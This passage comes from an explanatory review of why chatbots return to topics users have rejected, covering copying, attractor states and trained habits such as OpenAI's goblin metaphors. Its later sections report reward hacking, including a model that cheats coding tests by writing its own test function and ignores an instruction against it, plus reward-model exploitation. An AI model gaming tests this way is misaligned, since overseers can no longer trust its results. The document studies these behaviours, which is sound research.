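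The phone-agent experiment in *Visible but Not Avoided* raises a similar doubt. Its models favoured the edits they had already tried even after the researchers deleted the history, which left nothing to copy. A model's earlier words partly reflect its preferences, so researchers have to separate the two before concluding that the words cause the repetition. Gumaan did this by choosing the failed calls instead of letting the models make their own mistakes. A researcher could do the same in chat by inserting a suggestion the model would rarely make, such as learning to juggle, and then rejecting it.

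### Comparison with the clinical account

The copying explanation fairly closely resembles Cohen and Dehaene's theory of lingering activity. In both, an earlier response competes with the one the current situation requires, so both predict more returns to the earlier response after a vague request than after a precise one.

Text in a context does not fade over time as lingering activity does, and Gumaan's failed calls lost little of their influence when other steps came in between. Distance may still matter, but its effect may not be a steady decline. When Laban and colleagues had models summarise documents that arrived over eight turns, the models cited documents from the first and last turns more than those from the middle. If an assistant's own suggestions follow the same pattern, one made at the start of a conversation could have more influence later than one made halfway through.

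Each time the model returns to the topic, it also adds text that it can later copy. Under the theory of fading activity, each repetition can leave a fresh trace, but that trace soon weakens. Copies accumulate until their effect levels off, so a chatbot that has returned to meditation once should be more likely to do so again, even many turns later.

Neither account explains a habit that lasts much longer, such as D.W.'s tendency to say "paper". If a model keeps suggesting meditation to stressed users in separate conversations, the habit must come from its training.

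## Third explanation: conversations settle into states that are hard to leave

The third explanation accounts for the two clean replies in the CV dialogue more easily than copying does. On this account, the conversation has settled into a state in which the assistant looks after a stressed user as well as editing a CV. The rejection disturbs that state for a reply or two, and then the conversation drifts back.

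Researchers often call such a state an attractor. The word comes from the mathematics of repeated processes, where it means something stricter than "something that keeps happening".

### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a repeated process moves towards and returns to after small disturbances. For example, repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and so on towards 0. Starting from 0.5 approaches 0 faster. If we add 0.5 when the number is near 0, further squaring shrinks it towards 0 again, so 0 is an attractor.

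The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here is every number between −1 and 1. A bigger push, to 1.1, takes the number out of the basin, and it then grows without limit (1.21, 1.46, 2.14). An attractor can also be a cycle, where the process repeats the same few states in order.

To show that a process has an attractor, a researcher can start it from different states and check whether it ends in the same one, then disturb it and check whether it returns. Persistence alone is not enough. For example, a process that leaves every number unchanged is persistent, but it does not return to the original number after someone changes it.

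Researchers who study language models apply the word to three different things. Some feed a model's output back to it as input, or let two models talk to each other, and see where the text ends up. Some study long conversations in which somebody keeps sending new messages. Others study how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer while it processes a single piece of text. Of the three, the long conversations are the most like the CV dialogue.

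### Persistence from one reply to the next

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a model that has just behaved in a certain way is likely to do so again in its next reply. It studied refusals, false answers (hallucinations) and sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear. Three open models answered questions from six datasets, two for each behaviour, in 100 conversations per model and dataset. Because the questions came from datasets, they did not respond to anything the model had said.

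The researchers described each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Their chain has two states, because each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. They then added up the probabilities of staying in each state, a sum known as the trace:

trace = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent) = 1 + λ₂

If the previous reply made no difference, the trace would be 1. The chain's second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the probability of the behaviour after a reply that showed it, minus the probability after a reply that did not.

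The mean trace was 1.31 overall. It was nearly 1.6 on both refusal datasets, about 1.1 on both hallucination datasets, and 1.33 and 1.14 on the two sycophancy datasets. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 for hallucination and sycophancy. The team left out refusal for these two models because their providers filter some requests separately.

On the refusal dataset SORRY-Bench, the open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The difference between these rates, 0.57, is λ₂. Each further reply multiplies the remaining difference in refusal probability by λ₂, as the table shows for two imaginary conversations, one in which the model has just refused and one in which it has just answered.

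| Replies later | Chance of refusing if the model had refused | Chance of refusing if the model had answered | Share of the initial difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 33.0% | 57% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 51.8% | 32% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 62.5% | 19% |

For hallucination, with a λ₂ of 0.13, only 0.2% of the difference would remain after three replies. These calculations assume that only the latest reply matters. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also had a small influence, so the real decay is probably a little slower.

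### Whether this is a trap

The plain-language summary of *Old Habits Die Hard* describes a "geometric trap" that makes it difficult for a model to change direction. The researchers recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal activity at a given layer, at the start of each answer. They averaged these states separately for replies with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces (a rank correlation of 0.78).

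"Trap" seems too strong a word. Both conversations in the table approach the same long-run refusal rate, about 77%, regardless of how they began. A model that has just answered refuses the next question a third of the time, so a run of answers lasts about three replies on average.

The angles don't show that anything holds the model in place, either. When the team shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same, so the two kinds of reply were still about as far apart inside the models. But the mean trace fell to 1.06, which means the models switched between the two kinds almost freely. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

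The shuffled questions also raise a more basic doubt, because the order of the questions can produce persistence by itself. In the main experiment, the team arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before, to imitate a coherent conversation. Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about rude jokes, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. If a long run of weapons questions precedes an equally long run of jokes, 90% of the refusals come from the weapons questions, and the next question will usually be about weapons too. The chance that a refusal follows a refusal is then 82%, as is the chance that an answer follows an answer. The trace is 1.64, higher than the average for any of the six datasets, even though no reply has influenced another.

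With shuffled questions, the traces for refusal fell from 1.57 and 1.59 to 1.09 and 1.04. This could mean that the original question order caused most of the persistence, or that earlier replies influence a model only when they are relevant to the new question. Another test, run only on Llama-3.1-8B, helps decide between these explanations by comparing replies to the same question after different kinds of earlier reply. In this test, the two probabilities added up to 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, and 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy.

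One reply therefore does seem to influence the next, but the arrangement of the questions probably explains most of the persistence in refusal. The comparison is rough because the main figures are averages over three models. Still, if λ₂ is about 0.17, only about half a percent of the difference would remain after three replies.

Even a strong effect of this kind would not explain the CV dialogue well. Like copying of recent replies, it can explain why a model ignores a rejection in its next reply, but not why the model complies twice and then returns to the topic.

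Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for a pull towards a stable level of drift. In one experiment, open models played customers who were shopping or booking flights, and the researchers measured how far each model's predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's at every turn. The divergence levelled off instead of continuing to grow. Large divergences tended to shrink at the next turn, which the researchers interpret as a "restoring force", but random variation produces the same pattern. For example, a six on a die is usually followed by a lower number because five of the six faces are lower.

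They also found that reminding a model of its goal usually reduced the divergence at once, though it sometimes grew again later. That is closer to the CV dialogue, where a correction works for a while and then wears off. But the measure compares one model with another, so it cannot show whether a particular topic came back.

### Models that process their own output

The clearest evidence of attractors comes from experiments without a user. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then kept paraphrasing the latest version, for 15 rounds. Although many paraphrases were possible, the text soon began to alternate between two forms, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. The cycle persisted when the researchers varied the instructions or switched between four models.

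The model saw only the latest version in each round, so it cannot have been copying from a long record of earlier ones. This is good evidence that text can settle into a pattern without such a record. However, a paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the original, so the task held the topic constant and only the wording could settle.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns. They did this with 20 topics and several models. They then converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and subtracted the average for its topic, leaving numbers that mostly reflected how the model argued.

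The debates began in much the same place, but each model's replies moved towards their own region. Each model's final replies on different topics differed less from one another than from those of the nearest other model. The same regions appeared when the researchers dropped the roles of supporter and opponent, and when they repeated some of the debates.

These attractors are styles of reply, not topics. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, while Nemotron wrote forcefully and agreed with nearly everything. The method subtracted the topic, so it could not have found a pull towards meditation or any other subject. Still, the results make it plausible that an assistant drifts towards a habitual type of reply. If that type ends with a caring tip, the reply has to include a recommendation, and meditation is already in the context.

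When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the end states each reached with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partners' end states, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about a quarter. Text from another participant can therefore move a model far from where it would have settled, and a user writes half the turns in a chat.

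### Disturbing a loop

A model's end state is easier to call an attractor if the model returns to it after a disturbance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini. In the main version, the model continued a text for 30 steps, with each new passage added to those before it. Kaplanski inserted other text partway through and compared the run's end state with that of an undisturbed run from the same prompt.

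Two runs with no inserted text ended differently about 35% of the time, because the software picks words partly at random. Inserting about 40 tokens (two sentences) of text written to fit in was enough to raise this to 50%. Insertions never raised the rate by more than about 32 percentage points above the baseline.

Most of the changes also didn't last. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs moved to a new state after the insertion and were still there at the end. When it kept the whole text, this rose to about 50%, but only with insertions of around 1,500 tokens. How hard it is to move a loop out of its state therefore depends on what text the harness keeps, as well as on the model.

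"Drop the meditation" is only a few tokens long, so if small disturbances rarely last, the conversation might return to its old state. The comparison is loose, however, because post-training teaches a model to follow a user's instructions, and the inserted text was not one. Dialogue may also be easier to redirect than continuous prose. In loops arranged as a dialogue, 62% of runs ended differently after five neutral tokens were inserted, though some would have differed anyway. Kaplanski also cautions that the end states are clusters of similar text and do not prove that the model has attractors in the classical sense.

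### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

In the best-known case, the conversations do converge on a subject. Anthropic described it in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Two copies of the model talked to each other with almost no instructions, and in 90% to 100% of conversations they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with profuse thanks, Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

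The model also reached this state from very different starting points. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it got there within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. This is some evidence that the state is an attractor, but having something else to talk about usually prevented the model from reaching it.

When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage began. The full pattern therefore depended partly on a setup that required more replies when neither copy had anything new to reply to. One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping mention, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, so a small bias grows with every turn. A user interrupts this process by replying with a question about dates, but might strengthen it by warmly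 thanking the assistant for its concern.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models for Claude Mythos Preview's 2026 system card. Spiritual bliss was the end state in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, but in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emoji in 57% of its conversations. Claude Mythos Preview ended up talking repeatedly about its inability to end the conversation in 55% of its own. In one transcript, the goodbyes continued even after a copy promised not to answer again.

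The end state changed between model generations although the setup was much the same, so it must depend heavily on the model. Long conversations between copies may simply reveal a tendency that training had already produced.

### Convergence across layers

In a model, the repeated process is passing information through successive layers. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that prompts about the same concept can produce very similar hidden states at a certain layer, even if they share few words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for a question about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom were almost identical at layer 24. Chytas and Singh hypothesize that the layers draw each prompt's hidden state towards an attractor for its concept.

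Two other studies changed hidden states directly. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that hidden states displaced in the middle layers tended to return to their usual path. Displacements in the second-to-last layer had much more erratic effects. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an artificial change to the hidden states also faded over later layers.

These experiments test for a return more directly than most studies of conversation do. But a model starts again at its first layer for every token, and only the text of the conversation carries over between turns. The model therefore cannot stay in one of these internal states between the user's rejection and the request about the education section.

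The convergence could still help explain how a topic returns in new words, which was a weak point of the copying explanation. If "meditation" and "a few quiet minutes with your eyes closed" produce similar hidden states, a model might pick up the idea from its earlier reply without repeating the phrase. None of the three studies tested this with a rejected topic.

### What attractors add to copying

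Since only text carries over between turns, whatever keeps a conversation in a state must be in that text or in the model's weights. Copying and trained habits are the obvious candidates. So an attractor is better understood as a pattern these causes may produce over many turns than as a separate cause. The idea is still useful if it predicts something that copying alone doesn't.

If conversations settle into states that are hard to leave, wellbeing advice should become rarer after a rejection and then return towards its earlier level, even though the assistant has written several replies without any. If the assistant were instead copying its recent replies, the advice should stay rare.

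But a strong attractor would also draw in conversations where nobody had mentioned meditation. The topic's baseline rate would then be high, and the earlier suggestion would explain little. This explanation can account for returns in the strict sense only if there are at least two basins, one with wellbeing advice and one without, and the assistant's first suggestion moves the conversation into the one with it. Kaplanski's undisturbed twins show that the same prompt can lead to different end states, but not that a single suggestion determines which one.

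The user's messages make settling less likely in any case. When models talk to themselves, each tendency can build on the last. The CV dialogue is close to the worst case for this explanation because the user makes a precise editing request at every turn. The explanation should work best when a user writes little more than "OK" or "go on", or when an agent runs for many steps alone.

Stuck-in-set perseveration is the closest match among the clinical types, because a way of responding persists rather than a particular word. But a patient keeps sorting by the old rule despite the correction, while the assistant complies at first and relapses later. The clinical account also proposes a cause, poor executive control, whereas calling something an attractor only describes its behavior.

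Researchers could test the explanation by following conversations for about 20 turns after the rejection, using the same user messages each time. Some conversations would include the original suggestion and its rejection, and others would include neither. They would count all wellbeing advice as well as mentions of meditation. If both groups ended with the same rate of advice, the model would have a general tendency to give it that the conversation had not changed. If the advice dipped after the rejection, recovered, and then stayed more common than in the other group, that would be evidence of two basins.

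## Fourth explanation: training rewarded the topic

According to the fourth explanation, post-training made the model more likely to raise certain topics, and a user's one-sentence rejection has to overcome that tendency. A chatbot that suggests meditation to a stressed job hunter, for example, may have learned to do so in post-training. If this explanation is right, the model should also raise the topic in new conversations where nobody has mentioned it, which the other explanations don't require.

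The habit can persist even if the rejection has a real effect. Suppose rejecting a topic always lowers its log-probability by 1.5 nats, making it about 22% as likely as before. A topic that the model would otherwise raise in 3% of replies falls to 0.7%, and the user will probably not see it again. One that it would raise in 40% of replies falls to 9%, and is more likely than not to come back within ten replies. In Rana's single-word experiment, the prohibition likewise failed most often for words the model was very likely to use anyway.

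### The goblins

In the best-documented case of this kind, several OpenAI models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this happened.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

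Nobody was much alarmed until the numbers rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as in everything else.

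A prompt that asks for playful language could explain some of that without training. OpenAI also examined its reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The company compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with those words higher.

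That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to replies without it. As training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. (For instance, if the rate rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.) OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's replies as examples for later training, so a tic that one reward favoured can enter the examples used to train other behaviour. The example replies for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

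OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. This is good evidence that the habit was now in the model's weights and no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes.

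The reward may have amplified the habit rather than created it. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) searched their own ChatGPT history and found that goblins and gremlins began appearing in earnest in late March 2025, months before GPT-5.1. The blogger notes that people on Tumblr and Reddit often call themselves goblins. OpenAI also says the habit may have started earlier.

The habit also spread unevenly across ChatGPT's personalities. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, but fell under Efficient and Professional. A trained habit evidently still depends on context, and a prompt for businesslike prose seems to mostly suppress it.

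### Why a habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread in two small open models. They trained each model on replies that all mentioned a goblin, using only the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Under that prompt, Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its replies and Llama-3.1-8B in 60.1%. Under other prompts, the average rates were not far below, at 39.4% and 50.5%.

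The habit was much more confined to the training prompt when that prompt described a distinctive character. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than elsewhere. Going by these results, a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt should not have spread the habit far beyond it.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why the habit might have spread anyway. When they trained a model to mention goblins under one system prompt, the goblin rate under other prompts was only 0.4%, averaged over three training prompts. When the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, its rate under other prompts was already 46.4%, and the same further training raised it to 68.0%. So if OpenAI's models already mentioned goblins occasionally in ordinary chat, as the blogger's history suggests,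 rewarding goblins under Nerdy could have encouraged them everywhere. The comparison is loose because Zhao and colleagues trained on example replies, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on far larger models.

Penalising any change in how the model replied when it had no system prompt also largely confined the habit to the training prompt. The penalty cut the rate under other prompts to 4.5% for Qwen and 6.1% for Llama, without lowering the rate under the training prompt.

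### What an instruction can do against a habit

GPT-5.5 already had the habit, so OpenAI tried to suppress it in Codex, its coding agent, with an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", then lists other creatures and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant to the request. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

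OpenAI has not said how well this worked. The closest thing to a test is a small experiment in the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Five models were asked short questions ten times each, with and without the Codex prompt. One question was to name a creature starting with G, and another was to name a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never answered "goblin" to either. The table shows how often the other three did.

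| Model | Creature, no prompt | Creature, Codex prompt | Favourite word, no prompt | Favourite word, Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The drop for GPT-5.2 is too large to be explained by chance. The three extra goblins from GPT-5.4 fit the first explanation, since the prompt names goblins, but with ten samples they could easily be chance. The Codex prompt also contains thousands of words about coding, any of which might have changed the answers.

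GPT-5.5, the model the instruction was written for, produced no goblins under either condition, and the post cited this as evidence against a training artefact. OpenAI later showed that training was the cause. The test missed the habit because it asked for one-word answers, while the goblins appeared in metaphors in longer, chattier replies. Anyone measuring how often a model suggests meditation by default could make the same mistake by asking it for a relaxation technique instead of testing it in a conversation with a stressed user about a CV.

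Zhao and colleagues measured more cleanly how far an instruction can suppress a trained behaviour, though they studied a different behaviour, accepting harmful requests. After they trained Qwen3-4B to accept such requests, it accepted 100% of them with no system prompt and 26.2% with a prompt to refuse them. Before this training, it accepted none in either condition.

In another experiment, they rewarded the same model for passing coding tests that it could cheat by writing its own test function. After training, it cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to resort to "reward hacking". The instruction did not reduce the cheating, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The model may not have connected the phrase "reward hacking" with what it was doing, whereas a user who says "Drop the meditation" names the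 topic.

A long conversation can strengthen the habit. In TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), a writer preparing a presentation with ChatGPT quotes eight goblin phrases from a single conversation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." Another mentions "the same file-format goblin we ran into with Keynote", so by then the model was also repeating its own earlier joke. Training probably led to the first mention of a goblin, and some of the later ones probably came from the model copying its earlier messages. The writer added "don't mention goblins!" to ChatGPT's standing instructions but does not report the result.

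### Rewarding one reply at a time

The goblins came from a reward that favoured the wrong thing. Training might also cause models to return to a rejected topic by failing to reward them for staying off it. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) explains that early preference training scored single replies, although newer methods can score whole conversations. When replies are scored singly, an assistant that answers a rejection with "Understood, I'll stick to the CV" earns full score for that reply, and breaking the promise three turns later does not lower that score. The closing tip may also score well every time because it makes the reply look caring.

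Single-reply training can give some signal about old rejections, because the scorer normally sees the conversation so far and can mark down a tip about meditation if the user has already turned meditation down. But the signal will be weak if few training conversations contain a rejection followed by several turns on something else, or if scorers rarely notice the rejection.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show how far a slight preference in the scorer can carry a model. For each prompt their model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict people's preferences, scored them. Each reply's advantage was its score minus the group's average:

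Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r₁₆)/16

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose eight of the 16 replies end with a wellbeing tip and the scorer rates these 0.2 higher, other things being equal. Each of the eight then has an advantage of +0.1 and each of the others −0.1, so the tip becomes more common. This repeats with each prompt until nearly every reply has one.

In the creative-writing experiment, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. In the counselling experiment, the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", and many ended with a question offering two options. The counselling model's score on an independent benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the reward kept rising.

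"Galactic" is close to a pure case of the fourth explanation. That model put space into nearly every story, so a user who asked it for a story and said "no space this time" would be asking it to go against that tendency.

Baldo and colleagues also tried training on up to four replies in a row, with a simulated patient answering in between, so that the reward model could detect when a reply repeated an earlier one. The counselling model still got worse, partly through the same habits. But the reward was the average of four separate scores, so the experiment didn't test the effect of scoring the conversation as a whole. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons aimed at the known habits didn't help either, because the counselling model developed mostly new ones. OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward may be similarly limited, because the next reward may favour something else.

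Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about rejected answers in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems in a single attempt, and then told the trained model to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Models that other developers had trained in this way also gave a smaller share of distinct answers than before that training. The share fell from 57.6% to 51.7% for one model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for another.

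Liu and colleagues attribute this to such training concentrating probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent attempts agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. With three answers at 50%, 30% and 20%, that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. If training shifts them to 90%, 5% and 5%, the chance rises to about 82%, so the model can repeat its first answer without copying it.

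Training the model on sequences of attempts with "try again" in between improved its success over several turns by up to 14%. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 method that learned from preferences over entire conversations and outperformed ordinary single-reply training. Both results support the argument that single-reply training leaves something out. They also show that developers have had alternatives for some time and may well use them, so single-reply training may not be the cause in every current chatbot. None of this work tested whether a model returns to a topic after the user rejects it.

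### Engagement as a target

A habit that prolongs conversations is poor evidence that a developer was aiming at engagement. Critics often suspect that companies, for commercial reasons, train chatbots to keep people talking. A reward for longer conversations would plausibly favour suggestions, offers and closing questions, since each gives the user something to answer. The two-option questions in the counselling experiment look like a product of such a reward, but the actual reward was based on psychologists' judgements of single replies, and nobody had asked for longer sessions.

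It is also unclear whether an engagement reward would favour rejected topics. A user who has said no to meditation may respond to a second suggestion with irritation, which prolongs the conversation, or may leave, as PITCH's user did. Rewarding the length of a single session could therefore encourage the model to return to a rejected topic, but rewarding it when users come back the next week would probably discourage this. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without an engagement reward and counting how often each version returns to rejected topics.

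### Whether a habit can explain a return

The goblins were a verbal habit that no one had rejected before OpenAI wrote its instruction. A habit that appears equally often with or without a rejection raises the baseline rate of mentions, but it doesn't count as a return to the topic.

This objection is serious, but the explanation still has two uses. It can explain unwelcome mentions that don't exceed the baseline. Crisis referrals may largely fit this description, since every chatbot in the audit made them before the user had refused anything. A habit also easily explains the two replies without the tip in the CV dialogue. If each reply has a 12% chance of containing the tip, gaps of several replies are normal, even without any influence fading and returning.

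Training could produce returns in the strict sense if it rewarded a habit that depends on the conversation, such as referring back to earlier topics. A reply that refers back to the user's stress looks attentive, and a hurried scorer might reward it without noticing that the user had closed the subject. The model would then raise meditation more often because it had come up earlier in the conversation. This is a guess about training, and such a habit would be hard to distinguish from copying by reading the replies alone.

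Morton and Munakata's theory of competition between a latent habit and an active memory of the current rule is the closest match among the clinical theories. It fits the refusal experiment well, since the instruction weakened the trained behaviour without removing it. Zhao and colleagues also found a hint of where such a habit acts by replacing a trained model's internal activity with the untrained model's, one layer at a time. Habits that had spread widely depended more on activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, while local habits depended more on activity at the system prompt. Every reply starts with that marker, so a habit tied to it can appear in any conversation, including one where the user has just objected.

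The juggling test proposed for copying would also work here. A researcher would have the assistant suggest meditation in some conversations and juggling in others, have the user reject each in the same words, and compare how often the assistant later mentions each topic with how often it does so in fresh conversations. If the assistant kept mentioning meditation at its usual rate but almost never mentioned juggling, a habit from training would explain the return to meditation. If it returned to juggling too, something in the conversation must have caused that.

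## Do models miss the rejection, or register it and fail to act?

When an assistant suggests meditation again after agreeing to drop it, it may have lost track of the rejection, or the rejection may still influence its replies but too weakly to stop the suggestion. The four explanations differ on how strong that influence is. If naming is the cause, "Drop the meditation" makes another suggestion more likely overall. If copying is the cause, the rejection has little effect, just as the meaning term for the error messages was small. If the conversation has settled into a state, the rejection works for a few replies and then wears off. If training is the cause, the rejection may work as well as any other instruction and still be too weak to overcome a strong habit.

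Researchers have tested models on related tasks that require giving up a rule, a tool, a subject or an instruction. Some of these tests also check whether the model registered the change, meaning only that its reasoning or its answer to a question reflects the change.

### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to abandon a sorting rule when feedback shows that it no longer works. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an accuracy of 25.1% for ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo after a rule change, about the 25% expected from picking one of the four key cards at random. Results for later models seem to conflict.

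*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found six open models far less accurate than people. A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported that three commercial models could match or beat people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models. Most did about as well as people, but a few did very badly. The table compares results for cards described in words.

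| Study | Models | Reasoning before answering | Result | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Six open models, up to 72 billion parameters | No | 27% to 44% correct | 70% to 80% |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.3 to 0.5 rules completed | 4.7 |
| Hao and colleagues | The same three | Yes | 4.6 to 5.0 rules completed | 4.7 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten models, including GPT-5 | Yes | Score of 0.76 to 0.85 for eight models, 0.30 and 0.23 for the others | 0.82 |

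The results mostly agree once we separate models that reason step by step from models that answer at once. De Langis and colleagues deliberately left reasoning out because people take about a second per card, and they wanted to compare people with models that answer without deliberating. Hao and colleagues tested both ways of answering, and their models also failed when they had to answer at once.

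Reasoning can make a large difference, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without reasoning, the model completed one rule in each of five runs and none in the other five. Its average of 15.9 perseverative errors across all ten runs must therefore come from the five runs in which it completed a rule, at about 32 errors each over the roughly 48 remaining cards. With reasoning, it completed five rules in every run and averaged only 6.3 perseverative errors. Several of those were unavoidable, because Hao and colleagues also count the first mistake after each rule change.

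Claude had the same kind of feedback in its context with or without reasoning, but reasoning let it write down which rule the feedback supported before it chose a card. This suggests that the models often fail to use information they have, and it fits the evidence that some patients do better when they put their decisions into words.

The perseverative errors that de Langis and colleagues report are harder to interpret. These errors did not become rarer as the models saw more cards under a new rule, but that doesn't always mean a model favoured the old rule. Gemma 2 9B followed the current rule on 27% of cards, the previous rule on 36% and neither on 36%, which is close to what choosing among colour, shape and number at random would produce. Qwen2 7B looks more like a patient who perseverates. It followed the current rule on 44% of cards and the previous one on 50%, and rarely did anything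 else.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Hao and colleagues had told their models that the rule would never combine two features. Without that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 2.6 rules instead of 4.8, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 0.3 fewer. De Langis and colleagues used 30 versions of their prompts and found that switching versions could change which of two models did better.

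Reasoning doesn't always help, either. Haznitrama and colleagues measured how often a model went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. On a harder version with four rules, GPT-5 never did this, while Qwen3-VL-235B did it 51% of the time and GLM-4.5V 68%. With three rules, GLM-4.5V did it only 2% of the time, so it could use feedback when there was less to keep track of. Short notes on the last six results tended to help on the hardest picture version, although they repeated information already in the context. With so few models, that improvement could be due to chance.

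*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that most models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people made fewer. But in Hao and colleagues' study, people also made more perseverative errors than other errors, 6.9 against 2.8. Differences in how researchers count the errors probably explain some of the disagreement.

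A user who rejects meditation states the new rule outright, so a model could fail at cards and still respect rejections.

### Agents whose tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaced the cards with software tools. The agents arranged meetings over 90 turns and had three groups of tools, A, B and C, for looking up free times. The groups did the same job under different names, but only one worked at a time. After turn 15, group A stopped working without warning and group B started. A tool that didn't work returned only a failure message.

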